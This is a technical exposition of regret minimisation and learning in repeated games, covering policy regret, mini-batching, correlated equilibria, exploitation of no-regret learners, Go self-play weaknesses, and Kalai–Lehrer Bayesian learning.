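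$$P_T=p\,(T-1).$$

With two actions, $p$ is at least ½, so policy regret over 1,000 rounds is at least 499.5. External regret is zero because the learner's current action never affects its current reward.

The opponent does not need to know the learner's program, because with two actions there are only two opponents of this kind, and every learner does badly against at least one. The opponent does not have to be hostile either. *On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (2022) proves a similar result for a coordination game, where the reward is 1 if both players choose the same action and 0 otherwise. For example, a learner that eventually commits to whatever has worked best so far can have large regret against some adaptive partners.

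An opponent who knows the learner's program can harm the learner even when no first move is fatal. Arora, Dekel and Tewari describe an opponent that simulates EXP3 on the learner's history and sets each action's loss to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. Against this opponent, EXP3 ends up choosing all actions about equally often and loses a constant amount per round. A learner that always repeated one action would lose much less, because the simulated EXP3 would soon assign that action a low probability.

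### Mini-batching

Arora, Dekel and Tewari show that a method called mini-batching can turn any algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret, provided the opponent's memory is bounded.

1. Divide the $T$ rounds into batches of $\tau$ rounds each, with $\tau$ greater than $m$.
2. At the start of each batch, ask the original algorithm for one action.
3. Play that action in every round of the batch.
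4. Give the algorithm the average reward of the batch, as if the batch had been a single round.

After the first $m$ rounds of a batch, the opponent remembers only the repeated action, so it behaves as if the learner had always played that action. Holding the opponent's history fixed and letting the opponent react therefore give the same comparison in all but the first $m$ rounds of each batch.

Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat and $\tau = 47$. A batch of cooperation after a batch of defection scores 0 in the first round and 2 in each of the other 46, an average of 1.96. A batch of defection after a batch of cooperation scores 3 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.04. The original algorithm now receives evidence that cooperation is better, whereas defection always looked better by 1 in single rounds.

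If the original algorithm's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, then

$$P_T\le\tau\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

The first term is the original regret over $T/\tau$ batches, multiplied by the length of a batch. The second is the cost of the $m$ rounds in each batch when the opponent still remembers the previous action, and the third covers any rounds left over at the end. Longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. If $R(J)$ is proportional to $J^q$, the two are of the same order when $\tau$ is about $T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$, and policy regret is then at most of order

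$$T^{1/(2-q)}.$$

A square-root bound has $q=1/2$ and becomes $T^{2/3}$.

The constants matter in practice. With two actions, EXP3's external regret over $J$ batches is at most $\sqrt{14\,J\ln 2}$. Arora, Dekel and Tewari choose the batch size from the number of rounds $T$ and the number of actions alone, which gives batches of about 47 rounds when $T$ is a million. Against an opponent with a memory of 1, the policy regret bound is then about 42,700, or 0.043 per round. With a memory of 20, it is 0.45 per round, which is almost useless when rewards cannot exceed 1. Over only 1,000 rounds, even a memory of 1 gives a bound of about 0.43 per round.

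The algorithm does not need $m$ as an input, but anyone relying on the bound has to know it. If $m$ is an input, the algorithm can ignore the first $m$ rounds of each batch, and the original algorithm then needs a guarantee only against oblivious opponents. *Adaptive Regret Minimization in Bounded-Memory Games* (2011) had already used a similar reduction, which treats a block of rounds as one round of a simpler game.

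Arora, Dekel and Tewari did not know whether any method could beat $T^{2/3}$. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues showed that none can if the learner sees only the losses of the actions it takes, even when the opponent is oblivious except for adding a loss of 1 each time the learner switches actions. In their construction, the losses from two actions follow the same random walk, but one is always lower by $T^{-1/3}$. A learner that stays with one action cannot tell whether it is the better one, because it sees only the random walk. Over a million rounds, the difference is 0.01 per round, so staying with the worse action adds 10,000 to the learner's total loss. Finding the better action takes on the order of 10,000 switches, which add about the same amount.

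If the learner sees the rewards of all actions, it can avoid most switches and bring its regret back to $\sqrt{T}$. But this works only for switching costs. *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* (Feng and Loh, 2018) shows that a more general opponent with a memory of 1 can still force regret of about $T^{2/3}$ by imposing the loss from each action one round late. The best achievable rates, ignoring constants and logarithms, are as follows.

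| Opponent | Learner sees the reward of every action | Learner sees only its own reward |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | $\sqrt{T}$ | $\sqrt{T}$ |
| Oblivious, with a switching cost | $\sqrt{T}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Bounded memory | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ |
| Fully adaptive | $T$ | $T$ |

### When both kinds of regret can be low

One might expect low policy regret to imply low external regret. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, prove that the two can be incompatible. In one of their examples, the row player chooses $a$ or $b$ and the column player chooses $c$ or $d$:

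| | $c$ | $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$** | ¾, 1 | 0, 1 |
| **$b$** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

The column player always earns 1, so it has no regret whatever it does. Suppose it plays $c$ whenever the row player's last action was $a$, and $d$ whenever it was $b$. If the row player always plays $a$, it earns ¾ per round. Always playing $b$ would earn 0 because the column player would respond with $d$, so the row player's policy regret is zero. But $b$ would earn 1 against the column player's actual moves, so the row player's external regret is ¼ per round.

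To avoid external regret, the row player has to play $b$ after nearly every $a$. It then plays $a$ in at most about half the rounds, and because it earns something only in the round after an $a$, its average payoff is at most about ½. Its policy regret is therefore at least ¼ per round. So for every learner in this game, external regret, policy regret, or both grow in proportion to $T$.

The conflict disappears if both players use stable algorithms with low external regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the other player's last $m$ moves barely changes its action probabilities. For EXP3 and multiplicative weights, the family that includes Hedge, the differences add up to at most $m\sqrt{T}$ over $T$ rounds. Policy regret then exceeds external regret by at most a constant times this sum. Tit-for-tat is as unstable as possible, since changing one of the learner's moves completely changes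 its next response.

This result uses a narrower definition of policy regret, in which the comparison action replaces only the learner's last $m$ moves and everything earlier stays the same. It therefore does not show what would have happened if the learner had behaved differently from the start. Liu and colleagues also object that an opponent who barely responds to recent moves is hardly adaptive.

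If all players have low external regret, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. These are distributions over joint actions in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action if the others played as before. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues define a policy equilibrium, which accounts for how the others would react to the switch. It is a distribution over reaction rules rather than actions. Under it, some stable pattern of long-run play gives each player at least as much as any fixed action would, given the others' reactions. Players with low policy regret approach the set of policy equilibria.

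In the example above, the players are in a policy equilibrium when the row player always plays $a$ and the column player keeps its rule. Two tit-for-tat players who always cooperate are also in one, because switching to constant defection would reduce a player's reward from 2 to 1. Neither outcome is a coarse correlated equilibrium. However, every coarse correlated equilibrium, including constant mutual defection, corresponds to a policy equilibrium. Low policy regret therefore makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it.

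Liu and colleagues go further and compare the learner with policies that can themselves react and change over time. Two tit-for-tat players have low regret by this measure too. Low regret is achievable only if the comparison policies don't change too quickly and neither they nor the opponents have perfect memory. Liu and colleagues assume that the influence of past moves fades exponentially. In their experiments, minimizing this regret can lead to more cooperative outcomes with higher rewards in games such as the stag hunt, where players do best if they all cooperate, but cooperating is risky because the others may not.

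### Markov games

In a Markov game, two players act in a shared environment whose next state depends on the current state and both players' actions. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games that repeat in episodes of $H$ steps. In each episode, the opponent chooses its policy in response to the learner's last $m$ policies, including the current one. So even an opponent with $m=1$ knows the learner's current policy when choosing its own, much as taxpayers can respond to a tax policy that the government announces in advance.

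Nguyen-Tang and Arora identify three barriers to learning in this setting, including these two. An opponent with unlimited memory can force policy regret proportional to $T$, much as in the simpler games above. In games whose number of states grows in proportion to the number of steps per episode, $H$, an opponent who ignores the learner but changes its own policy arbitrarily between episodes can force regret of order $\sqrt{A^H T}$, where $A$ is the learner's number of actions. With 2 actions and 40 steps, $\sqrt{A^H T}$ is about a million times $\sqrt{T}$.

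The third barrier remains even if the opponent follows one fixed rule and responds only to the learner's current policy. If the rule is arbitrary, its response to one policy gives no information about its response to any other, however similar. The learner may have to try every policy. With 10 states, 2 actions and 10 steps, there are $2^{100}$ deterministic policies, or about $10^{30}$.

Nguyen-Tang and Arora therefore require the opponent to be consistent. If two of the learner's policies choose actions the same way in a given state at a given step, the opponent must respond to both in the same way there. For $m>1$, the condition applies to sequences of policies. In the example, the learner then has only $10\times10\times2=200$ responses to learn, one for each combination of step, state and action, and policy regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ becomes achievable.

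The paper argues that an opponent with its own interests has reason to behave consistently. But a rational opponent can violate the consistency condition, because its best move in one state may depend on what the learner will do later. The guarantee tolerates small inconsistencies, though it weakens in proportion to their size and to $T$. The paper's algorithms need a reasonable number of episodes, but they may require too much computation to be practical because they must search the whole set of policies.

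*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the theory to games where each player sees only signals about the state. The opponent's behaviour must change smoothly with the learner's behaviour as the opponent observes it. The learner's observations must reveal differences between the possible environments within a few steps, and the learner's candidates must include both the true environment and the opponent's true response rule.

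The algorithm finds the candidates that fit the data well and adopts the policy that would earn the most under the most favourable of them. Before collecting data, it plays this policy for $m-1$ episodes so that the opponent's memory contains only that policy. It switches policy when it reaches a preset limit, which doubles each time, or as soon as the data contradict the candidate it relied on. Without the second rule, it could keep a bad policy for a constant fraction of all episodes.

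Policy regret is again of order $\sqrt{T}$ for a given game, and Arora proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. The rate is lower than the $T^{2/3}$ for bounded memory in the table above because the opponent's response rule does not change. Similarly, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found that with switching costs, regret of roughly $\sqrt{T}$ is possible if the losses come from a fixed distribution instead of a drifting random walk, even when the learner sees only its own rewards.

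### Which measure to use

External regret is enough if the learner's actions don't affect later rewards, as with the small investor. If they do, the guarantee should bound policy regret, and whoever relies on it needs either evidence that the opponent's memory fades or an upper limit on that memory that is small compared with the number of rounds.

Regret grows even faster with the opponent's memory when the comparison is more demanding. *Model Selection for Average Reward RL with Application to Utility Maximization* (2024) considers learners that seek the best response to an opponent whose memory is unknown but at most $M$. Its algorithm avoids regret exponential in $M$, but the regret is still exponential in the opponent's actual memory, which the paper proves is unavoidable.

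Other measures that use hindsight have the same weakness as external regret. A competitive ratio divides what a policy earned by what it could have earned knowing all the requests in advance. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) points out that if the requests depend on the policy, so does the benchmark. It proves that even over two periods, some opponents can force every policy's ratio arbitrarily close to zero. In such settings, a low ratio is not evidence that a better policy exists.

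A typical symptom of choosing the wrong measure is low external regret together with persistently low rewards. The record of play may not show the cause. For example, after 1,000 rounds of constant defection against tit-for-tat, the data don't show how the opponent would have responded to cooperation, so nobody can calculate policy regret from them.

A learner can get some of the missing information by holding each action for several rounds. Suppose it alternates between ten rounds of cooperation and ten of defection against tit-for-tat. After the first block, each cooperation block yields 0 in its first round and 2 in each of the other nine, an average of 1.8 per round. Each defection block yields 3 in its first round and 1 in each of the others, an average of 1.2. Yet with the opponent's moves held fixed, defection looks better by 1 in every round. The disagreement between these two comparisons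 is evidence that the opponent reacts, and the time that rewards take to settle after a switch suggests how long its memory is. The test can permanently reduce the learner's rewards, because some opponents never cooperate again after the first defection.

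## What no-regret learning achieves among other learners

A learner is no-regret if its external regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. Hedge meets this condition even against players who react to it. If all the players are no-regret learners, their guarantees together restrict how the group can behave on average. In two-player zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss, the players' average strategies come close to optimal play, but in other games the guarantees allow much worse results.

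### Correlated and coarse correlated equilibria

Suppose several players repeat a game for $T$ rounds. Picking one of these rounds at random gives a distribution $\mu$ over joint actions. It is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no player $i$ would gain by switching to a fixed action $a'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[u_i(a)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\mu}[u_i(a', a_{-i})]$$

Here $u_i$ is player $i$'s reward and $a_{-i}$ are the other players' actions. The right-hand side minus the left is player $i$'s external regret against $a'$, divided by $T$. So if every player's regret per round is at most $\varepsilon$, no player can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by committing to a fixed action. Average play therefore approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria as regret per round shrinks. *Learning and Computation of Φ-Equilibria* (Anagnostides, Farina and Zhang, 2026) gives this proof in a more general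 form.

The players' actions can be correlated even if each player randomizes independently in every round, because they all react to the same history. In the game of chicken, two drivers approach a crossing. A driver who stops gets 0, one who goes while the other stops gets 1, and if both go, they crash and get −5 each. If they take turns, each averages 0.5. Against the other driver's same moves, always going would average −2 and always stopping would get 0, so taking turns is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But if each driver independently went half the time, they would crash in a quarter of the rounds and average −1. A guarantee about joint play therefore doesn't carry over to a driver who leaves the group and meets a new partner.

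In a correlated equilibrium, no player gains by deviating even after learning its own part. A traffic light is the usual illustration: a driver who sees red knows that the other driver has green, and so prefers to stop. The corresponding measure is swap regret, which compares the learner with every rule $\phi$ that replaces each action by some other action wherever it occurs:

$$\max_{\phi}\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[u_t(\phi(a_t)) - u_t(a_t)\big]$$

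If every player has low swap regret, average play approaches the set of correlated equilibria, by the same argument as before. Low external regret is not enough for this. Anagnostides and colleagues give an example in which a learner with three actions repeats the following cycle:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action that pays 1 (the others pay 0) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Learner's action | 3 | 1 | 2 |

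The learner earns 1 per cycle. Any fixed action would have earned the same, so its external regret is zero. But if it had played action 2 whenever it played action 1, and vice versa, it would have earned 3 per cycle.

Hedge can have swap regret proportional to $T$. Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour prevented this by running one copy of Hedge for each action. The copy for action $a$ learns what to play instead of $a$. In each round, the algorithm picks action probabilities that stay the same when each action is replaced by one drawn from its copy's distribution. Each copy then receives the rewards multiplied by the probability of that copy's action. With $N$ actions, swap regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T N \log N}$.

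### Zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, a minimax strategy guarantees a player as much as possible against the worst opponent. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that there is a value $v$ such that the row player can guarantee at least $v$ on average, and the column player can hold the row player to at most $v$. In matching pennies, $v$ is ½.

If both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to minimax. Let $g$ be the row player's average reward, and let $\varepsilon_R$ and $\varepsilon_C$ be the two players' regret per round.

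1. No fixed action would have earned the row player more than $g+\varepsilon_R$ per round. The column player's average strategy therefore holds any row player to $g+\varepsilon_R$, which means that $v$ is at most $g+\varepsilon_R$.
2. No fixed action by the column player would have held the row player below $g-\varepsilon_C$. The row player's average strategy therefore guarantees at least $g-\varepsilon_C$.
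3. Together, these show that the row player's average strategy guarantees at least $v-\varepsilon_R-\varepsilon_C$. The same argument works for the column player.

Suppose two players run Hedge for 10,000 rounds of matching pennies, and each sees the other's probabilities. Each has regret of at most 59, or 0.0059 per round, so each player's probability of heads, averaged over the game, is between 48.8% and 51.2%.

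In a zero-sum game, a player with low regret earns an average reward close to its minimax payoff or better, even if the other player does not have low regret. *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) gives a short proof. Whatever moves the opponent makes, some fixed action would have earned the learner at least its minimax payoff against the overall mix of those moves. The learner's average reward is lower than that action's by at most its regret per round, so it falls short of the minimax payoff by no more than that. This holds even if the opponent knows the learner's program and reacts to every move.

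### Averages that converge while play cycles

The result for zero-sum games is about the players' average strategies, and their current strategies may never settle down. In matching pennies, if the column player shows heads more often, the row player shifts towards heads too. The column player then shifts towards tails, and the row player follows. Their strategies can keep circling the equilibrium while the averages approach it. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) lists results in which the averages converge although play diverges, repeats periodically or is chaotic.

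Someone who trains two programs against each other and deploys the final versions may end up with a policy far from equilibrium, which an opponent could easily beat. To play the average strategy instead, they would have to store the earlier versions and pick one at random for each game.

Randomizing more can stop the cycling. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games*, analyse actor-critic learners, in which one component estimates how good each action is and another adjusts the policy. In a two-state version of matching pennies, the learners' play changes from periodic to almost periodic to chaotic as they give more weight to future rewards. Adding a bonus for unpredictable play suppresses the chaos and leads to a mixed equilibrium. The analysis assumes that the value estimates adapt much faster than the policy.

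### Why play need not reach a Nash equilibrium

Outside zero-sum games, even average play may stay away from every Nash equilibrium. *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2003) proves that a large class of learning rules, called uncoupled, cannot lead to Nash equilibrium in all games. An uncoupled rule can adjust a player's strategy based on everyone's current strategies and the player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. Hedge and most other learning algorithms are uncoupled, since a learner rarely knows the other players' payoffs.

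One of their proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced. Three players stand in a circle, and each chooses one of two actions, wanting to differ from the next player. In the basic version every mismatch pays 1, and the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action half the time. If one kind of mismatch pays player 1 slightly more, player 2's equilibrium strategy changes, because it must keep player 1 indifferent between its two actions.

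Suppose player 2 chooses its first action 51% of the time and the others choose theirs 50% of the time. This is not an equilibrium of the basic game, but it is the equilibrium of a second game in which one kind of mismatch gives player 1 a payoff of about 1.04. A rule that converges in the second game must leave player 2's 51% unchanged there. Player 2's own payoffs are the same in both games, so an uncoupled rule must also leave it unchanged in the basic game. The same applies to the other players, so no player directly corrects its own small deviations. Hart and Mas-Colell show that some small deviations from the equilibrium must then grow, because the growth rates in the different directions (the eigenvalues of the linearized system) add up to zero, whereas stability requires all of them to be negative.

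The theorem covers smooth, deterministic rules that depend only on the current strategies. Hart and Mas-Colell, in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that uncoupled players can find equilibria if they experiment at random and have some memory. If a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomizes, remembering the last two rounds is enough. However, *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that for some fixed $\varepsilon$, the number of rounds uncoupled players need to reach an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players, even if each has only two actions.

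Even learning rules that use every player's payoffs can fail to reach a Nash equilibrium. Milionis and colleagues prove that in some games, every continuous, deterministic rule that maps the players' current strategies to their next ones has starting points from which play doesn't end up at a Nash equilibrium. Their example is a variant of rock-paper-scissors whose equilibria form a six-sided loop. Roughly speaking, because the space of all strategy pairs has no hole, no continuous rule can move all of it onto the loop.

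Games with a loop of equilibria are exceptional, and for ordinary games Milionis and colleagues can construct a rule that always converges. But their construction probably takes exponential time, and in the published version Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023) conjecture that the impossibility extends to ordinary games under standard assumptions about computational complexity. The impossibility also holds for approximate equilibria in some games that are not exceptional. With payoffs between 0 and 1, no rule of this kind always converges to $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibria in these games, for $\varepsilon$ up to about 0.09.

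Hart and Mas-Colell find it striking that uncoupled players can reach correlated equilibria but not Nash equilibria, even though only correlated equilibria involve coordination. They tentatively suggest a conservation law, by which the coordination must come from either the equilibrium concept or the learning process. Players who know more about one another can do better, and Bayesian players whose priors include each other's actual policies eventually play almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

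### Outcomes that are bad for everyone

In the prisoner's dilemma, no-regret learners reach the Nash equilibrium, where both defect. Cooperating in a round lowers a player's payoff by exactly 1, so its external regret against constant defection equals the number of rounds in which it cooperated. With payoffs between 0 and 3, Hedge's regret over 10,000 rounds is at most about 177, so on average each player cooperates in at most 177 rounds. Both then earn little more than 1 per round, instead of the 2 they would earn from mutual cooperation. Arora and colleagues showed that low policy regret doesn't rule out this outcome either.

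A stronger guarantee for each player can make the players worse off together. In an example from Anagnostides and colleagues, two players choose among four actions. Both get 2 if both choose action 1 or both choose action 2. If one player chooses action 1 and the other chooses action 3, the first gets 0 and the second gets 3. The same payoffs result when one chooses action 2 and the other chooses action 4. Under every other combination, both get 0.

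If the players alternate between both choosing 1 and both choosing 2, each earns 2 per round. No fixed action would have earned a player more than 1.5, so this pattern of play is a coarse correlated equilibrium. But a player who had chosen 3 in place of 1 and 4 in place of 2 would have earned 3 per round, so players with low swap regret cannot keep alternating this way. In any correlated equilibrium of this game, the two players together earn at most 3 per round, compared with 4 when they alternate.

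In other games, low external regret has the opposite weakness of allowing bad play. Anagnostides and colleagues note that a coarse correlated equilibrium can consist of strictly dominated actions, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do. Correlated equilibria exclude such actions.

### Exploiting a known learner

An opponent who knows it faces a no-regret learner can steer the learner. The following game is an example from Deng and colleagues, with one small payoff set to 0.1. The opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column.

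| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The opponent gains only when it plays Bottom while the learner plays Right. If the opponent announced a fixed mixture in advance and the learner chose the best response, the opponent could never average more than 0, because it would have to play Bottom more than half the time, and then the learner would prefer Middle. The most a player can earn by announcing a mixture this way is its Stackelberg value.

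Now suppose they play 1,000 rounds, and the learner always takes the action that would have earned the most so far.

1. The opponent plays Top for 500 rounds. Left builds up a lead of 50 over Right, and the learner plays Left.
2. The opponent switches to Bottom. Left loses 1 per round, so after another 50 rounds its lead is gone.
3. The learner plays Right for the remaining 450 rounds, and the opponent earns 2 in each of them.

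The opponent earns about 900, or 0.9 per round. Middle would have earned the learner 1 in each of the last 450 rounds, but its total had fallen to −500 in the first half of the game, so it catches up only at the very end. The learner earns 0 overall. Always playing Middle or always playing Right would also have earned 0, and always playing Left would have lost 450, so the learner has no external regret. Its swap regret is 450, because it would have earned 450 more by playing Middle whenever it played Right.

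Deng and colleagues prove that the same plan works in long games against any learner that rarely chooses an action whose total is well below another action's. Such learners include Hedge and common versions of EXP3. As the 0.1 in the table gets smaller, the opponent's earnings approach 1 per round.

An opponent can get close to its Stackelberg value against any no-regret learner, provided that none of the learner's actions is weakly dominated. The opponent cannot get more than this value if the game is zero-sum, if the learner has only two actions, or if the learner has low swap regret. When a learner has low swap regret, each of its actions is nearly a best response to the opponent's average play in the rounds where the learner used that action, so the opponent does no better in those rounds than if it had announced that average in advance. *Playing against no-regret players* (2022), however,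 gives an example in which an opponent facing two no-regret learners earns less than its Stackelberg value.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026) prove in *The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always come within some fixed amount per round of the best possible plan for exploiting a learner. This hardness gives a learner little protection in practice, because the proof uses games whose number of actions can grow with the number of rounds. In the small game above, the opponent needs only two blocks of moves.

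### Self-play in Go

Many game-playing programs learn by self-play, playing against copies of themselves. Go should be a favourable case because it is a two-player zero-sum game. A minimax player who took each colour half the time would score at least 50% against anyone.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. These programs won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by leading it into serious blunders, although they did not play Go well in general. The same attack worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to beat such programs consistently without a computer's help.

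KataGo's policy must therefore be very far from minimax play, despite its strength against ordinary opponents. The convergence result does not apply to it, because nobody has shown that its training keeps regret low against every strategy. Self-play probably gave it little practice in positions that only a very different opponent would create. Wang and colleagues tested versions of KataGo that had been trained on the attack and found that the weakness remained.

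### Two agents that infer each other's intentions

Self-play can also fail when each agent models the other explicitly. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which noise sometimes flips a player's intended action. Their agent treats the other player's intention as hidden and infers it from what happened. It also learns how the other player reacts to each outcome, and plans several rounds ahead. Each condition had 30 runs of 5,000 rounds. In self-play, the share of rounds in which both players cooperated fell sharply between 10% and 15% noise:

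| Noise | Mutual cooperation | Learned probability that the other keeps cooperating for one round | The same for five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | 0.954 | 0.79 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.907 | 0.61 |
| 15% | 0.25 | 0.761 | 0.26 |

Some decline is unavoidable, because with 15% noise, two players who always meant to cooperate would both do so in only 72% of rounds. But the agents failed because each came to expect the other to defect deliberately at some point in the next five rounds. Both were right, since they were reasoning in the same way, and each retaliation then made the other agent more pessimistic. Mistaking accidents for hostility was not the cause, since even at 15% noise, the agents would have judged a pattern of defections caused by noise alone to be forgivable 97% of the time.

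The agent's learning method assumes that the other player follows a fixed rule, as tit-for-tat does. Mahadew and Shock report that mutual cooperation against tit-for-tat did not suddenly collapse and was about 0.70 under 10% noise. In their shorter tuning runs of 1,000 rounds, however, cooperation at 15% noise was almost the same against tit-for-tat (0.38) as in self-play (0.37), which weakens the contrast between the two.

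The tuning runs give clearer evidence that simultaneous learning is part of the problem. With 5% noise and the same planning horizon, both agents cooperated 82% of the time when they revised their models of each other every 50 rounds, but only 16% of the time when they revised them every 5 rounds. Slower revision keeps each agent's behavior stable for longer, which makes it easier for the other to learn.

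### Learning to cooperate with varied partners

Some researchers instead build learning-aware agents, which take into account that their own behaviour changes what the other player learns. Some of these agents calculate how their actions will affect the other player's next update. This requires knowing the other player's learning rule, and the method becomes inconsistent if the other player is learning-aware too. Other learning-aware agents learn slowly, over many of the other player's updates, which divides the agents into naive learners and agents that shape them.

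In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that agents can learn to cooperate without either device. They trained sequence models, networks that choose each action from the whole history so far, on 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy with randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating after each outcome. The agents had to work out which kind of opponent they faced during the game.

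Agents trained this way came to cooperate under both training algorithms that Weis and colleagues tried. The agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against each other, and also when they were told at the start whom they were playing. To cooperate, they therefore needed both the ability to react to the history of the game and a reason to learn about their opponent during it.

Weis and colleagues tested their explanation in stages, with ten random seeds. They first trained an agent only against the fixed strategies, and it learned to identify its opponent and adopt a best response within a single game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to extort the first, rewarding it just enough to make it cooperate while keeping the larger share. When two extortionists trained against each other, each made the other more cooperative.

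## When Bayesian agents can and cannot learn to predict one another

Most no-regret learners respond to past rewards without modelling the other players. A Bayesian player instead has a prior over the policies the others might follow. If each player's prior gives some weight, however small, to the policies the others actually follow, the players learn to predict one another and end up playing almost as they would in a Nash equilibrium. Such priors are hard to find because the other players' policies depend on their own priors.

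### Kalai and Lehrer's theorem

In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Kalai and Lehrer (1993) consider players who repeat the same game forever. Each player knows its own payoffs, sees everyone's past actions and maximizes its expected discounted reward. Kalai and Lehrer prove that if every player's prior contains a grain of truth about the others' policies, then for any $\varepsilon > 0$, with probability 1, there is a round after which the players behave almost exactly as in some $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

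The grain of truth implies absolute continuity, so by Blackwell and Dubins's theorem each player's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the history that the players actually produce. Since each player maximizes expected reward, accurate predictions lead it to choose a best response to what the others will actually do, which produces equilibrium play. Discounting ensures that small errors in the predictions cause only small errors in the expected reward. The players do not need to know one another's payoffs. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) points out that they also do not need to know that the others are Bayesian.

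Players who do not know their own payoffs can fail even with a grain of truth. In an example from Leike and colleagues, two Bayesian agents play matching pennies without knowing the game. The row player repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and the column player always shows heads. The column player wins a third of the time, but would win two thirds of the time by always showing tails. Each agent's prior leaves it nearly certain that any departure from its current behaviour would reduce its reward to 0 forever, so neither ever tries anything else.

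The game also has to continue forever, because the theorem sets no limit on how long learning takes. Sandroni and Werlang show in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'* that Kalai and Lehrer's condition does not imply approximate Nash play in games with a long but finite horizon.

### A prisoner's dilemma where the theorem applies

Kalai and Lehrer illustrate their theorem with a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The policy $g_n$ cooperates until round $n$ and defects from then on, but if the other player defects earlier, it defects in every later round. The policy $g_\infty$ never defects first. Each player's prior is a distribution over this class.

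The best reply to any such prior is also in the class. Once either player has defected, every policy in the class defects forever, and the best reply to permanent defection is to defect. The player therefore only has to choose when to defect if the other has not done so yet. If it chooses round $n$, its policy is $g_n$.

The prior determines the choice of $n$. With the payoffs used earlier, a player who waits one more round before defecting loses 1 now, because it gets 2 instead of 3 or 0 instead of 1. If the other player cooperates both in this round and in the next, waiting gains 2 in the next round, where the player gets 3 instead of 1. Waiting therefore pays if

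$$\Pr(\text{the other cooperates in this round and the next}) > \frac{1}{2\gamma}.$$

For $\gamma = 0.9$, the threshold is about 0.56. A player that initially gives $g_\infty$ a weight of 0.6 will never defect first, since this weight can only rise while the other player cooperates. A player that is almost certain of facing $g_{10}$ will defect in round 9, just before it expects the other to defect.

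Two players of the first kind cooperate forever. Two players of the second kind both defect in round 9, which surprises them. If their priors gave some weight to $g_9$, each then correctly predicts that the other will defect forever. Permanent cooperation and the permanent defection that begins in round 9 are both Nash equilibria of the repeated game, although the eight rounds of cooperation before the defection are not part of the second equilibrium.

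### Why adding tit-for-tat breaks the property

Leike and colleagues note that if one adds tit-for-tat to this class, the class no longer always contains the best reply. For example, suppose $\gamma = 0.9$ and a player gives probability 0.7 to $g_{10}$ and 0.3 to tit-for-tat. Its best plan is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in round 10. That defection earns 1 more whichever policy the other player is using. A tit-for-tat player will retaliate once, but this reduces the defector's payoff by only $0.3 \times 0.9 \times 2 = 0.54$ on average.

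The other player's move in round 10 shows which policy it was using. If it cooperated, it is playing tit-for-tat, and the first player should return to cooperation in round 11. No policy in the class defects first and then returns to cooperation, because every $g_n$ defects forever after a defection, and tit-for-tat never defects first.

Suppose this player meets a second one, whose prior covers the same class but who was confident of permanent cooperation. After the defection in round 10, the second player concludes that it is facing $g_{10}$ and that the first player will never cooperate again. In round 11 the first player cooperates, to which the second player had assigned probability zero. Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero, so the second player can no longer use its prior to predict what the first will do.

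Adding the missing policy to the second player's prior may change that player's best reply to one that the first player's prior doesn't include. Adding that reply to the first player's prior may then change the first player's policy again. More systematic classes have the same problem. According to the survey article *Belief Learning*, if each player believes that the other remembers only the last $k$ rounds, the best reply can require a longer memory, because the player uses earlier rounds to work out which of these policies it faces. Allowing a memory of $k+1$ rounds leads to the same problem.

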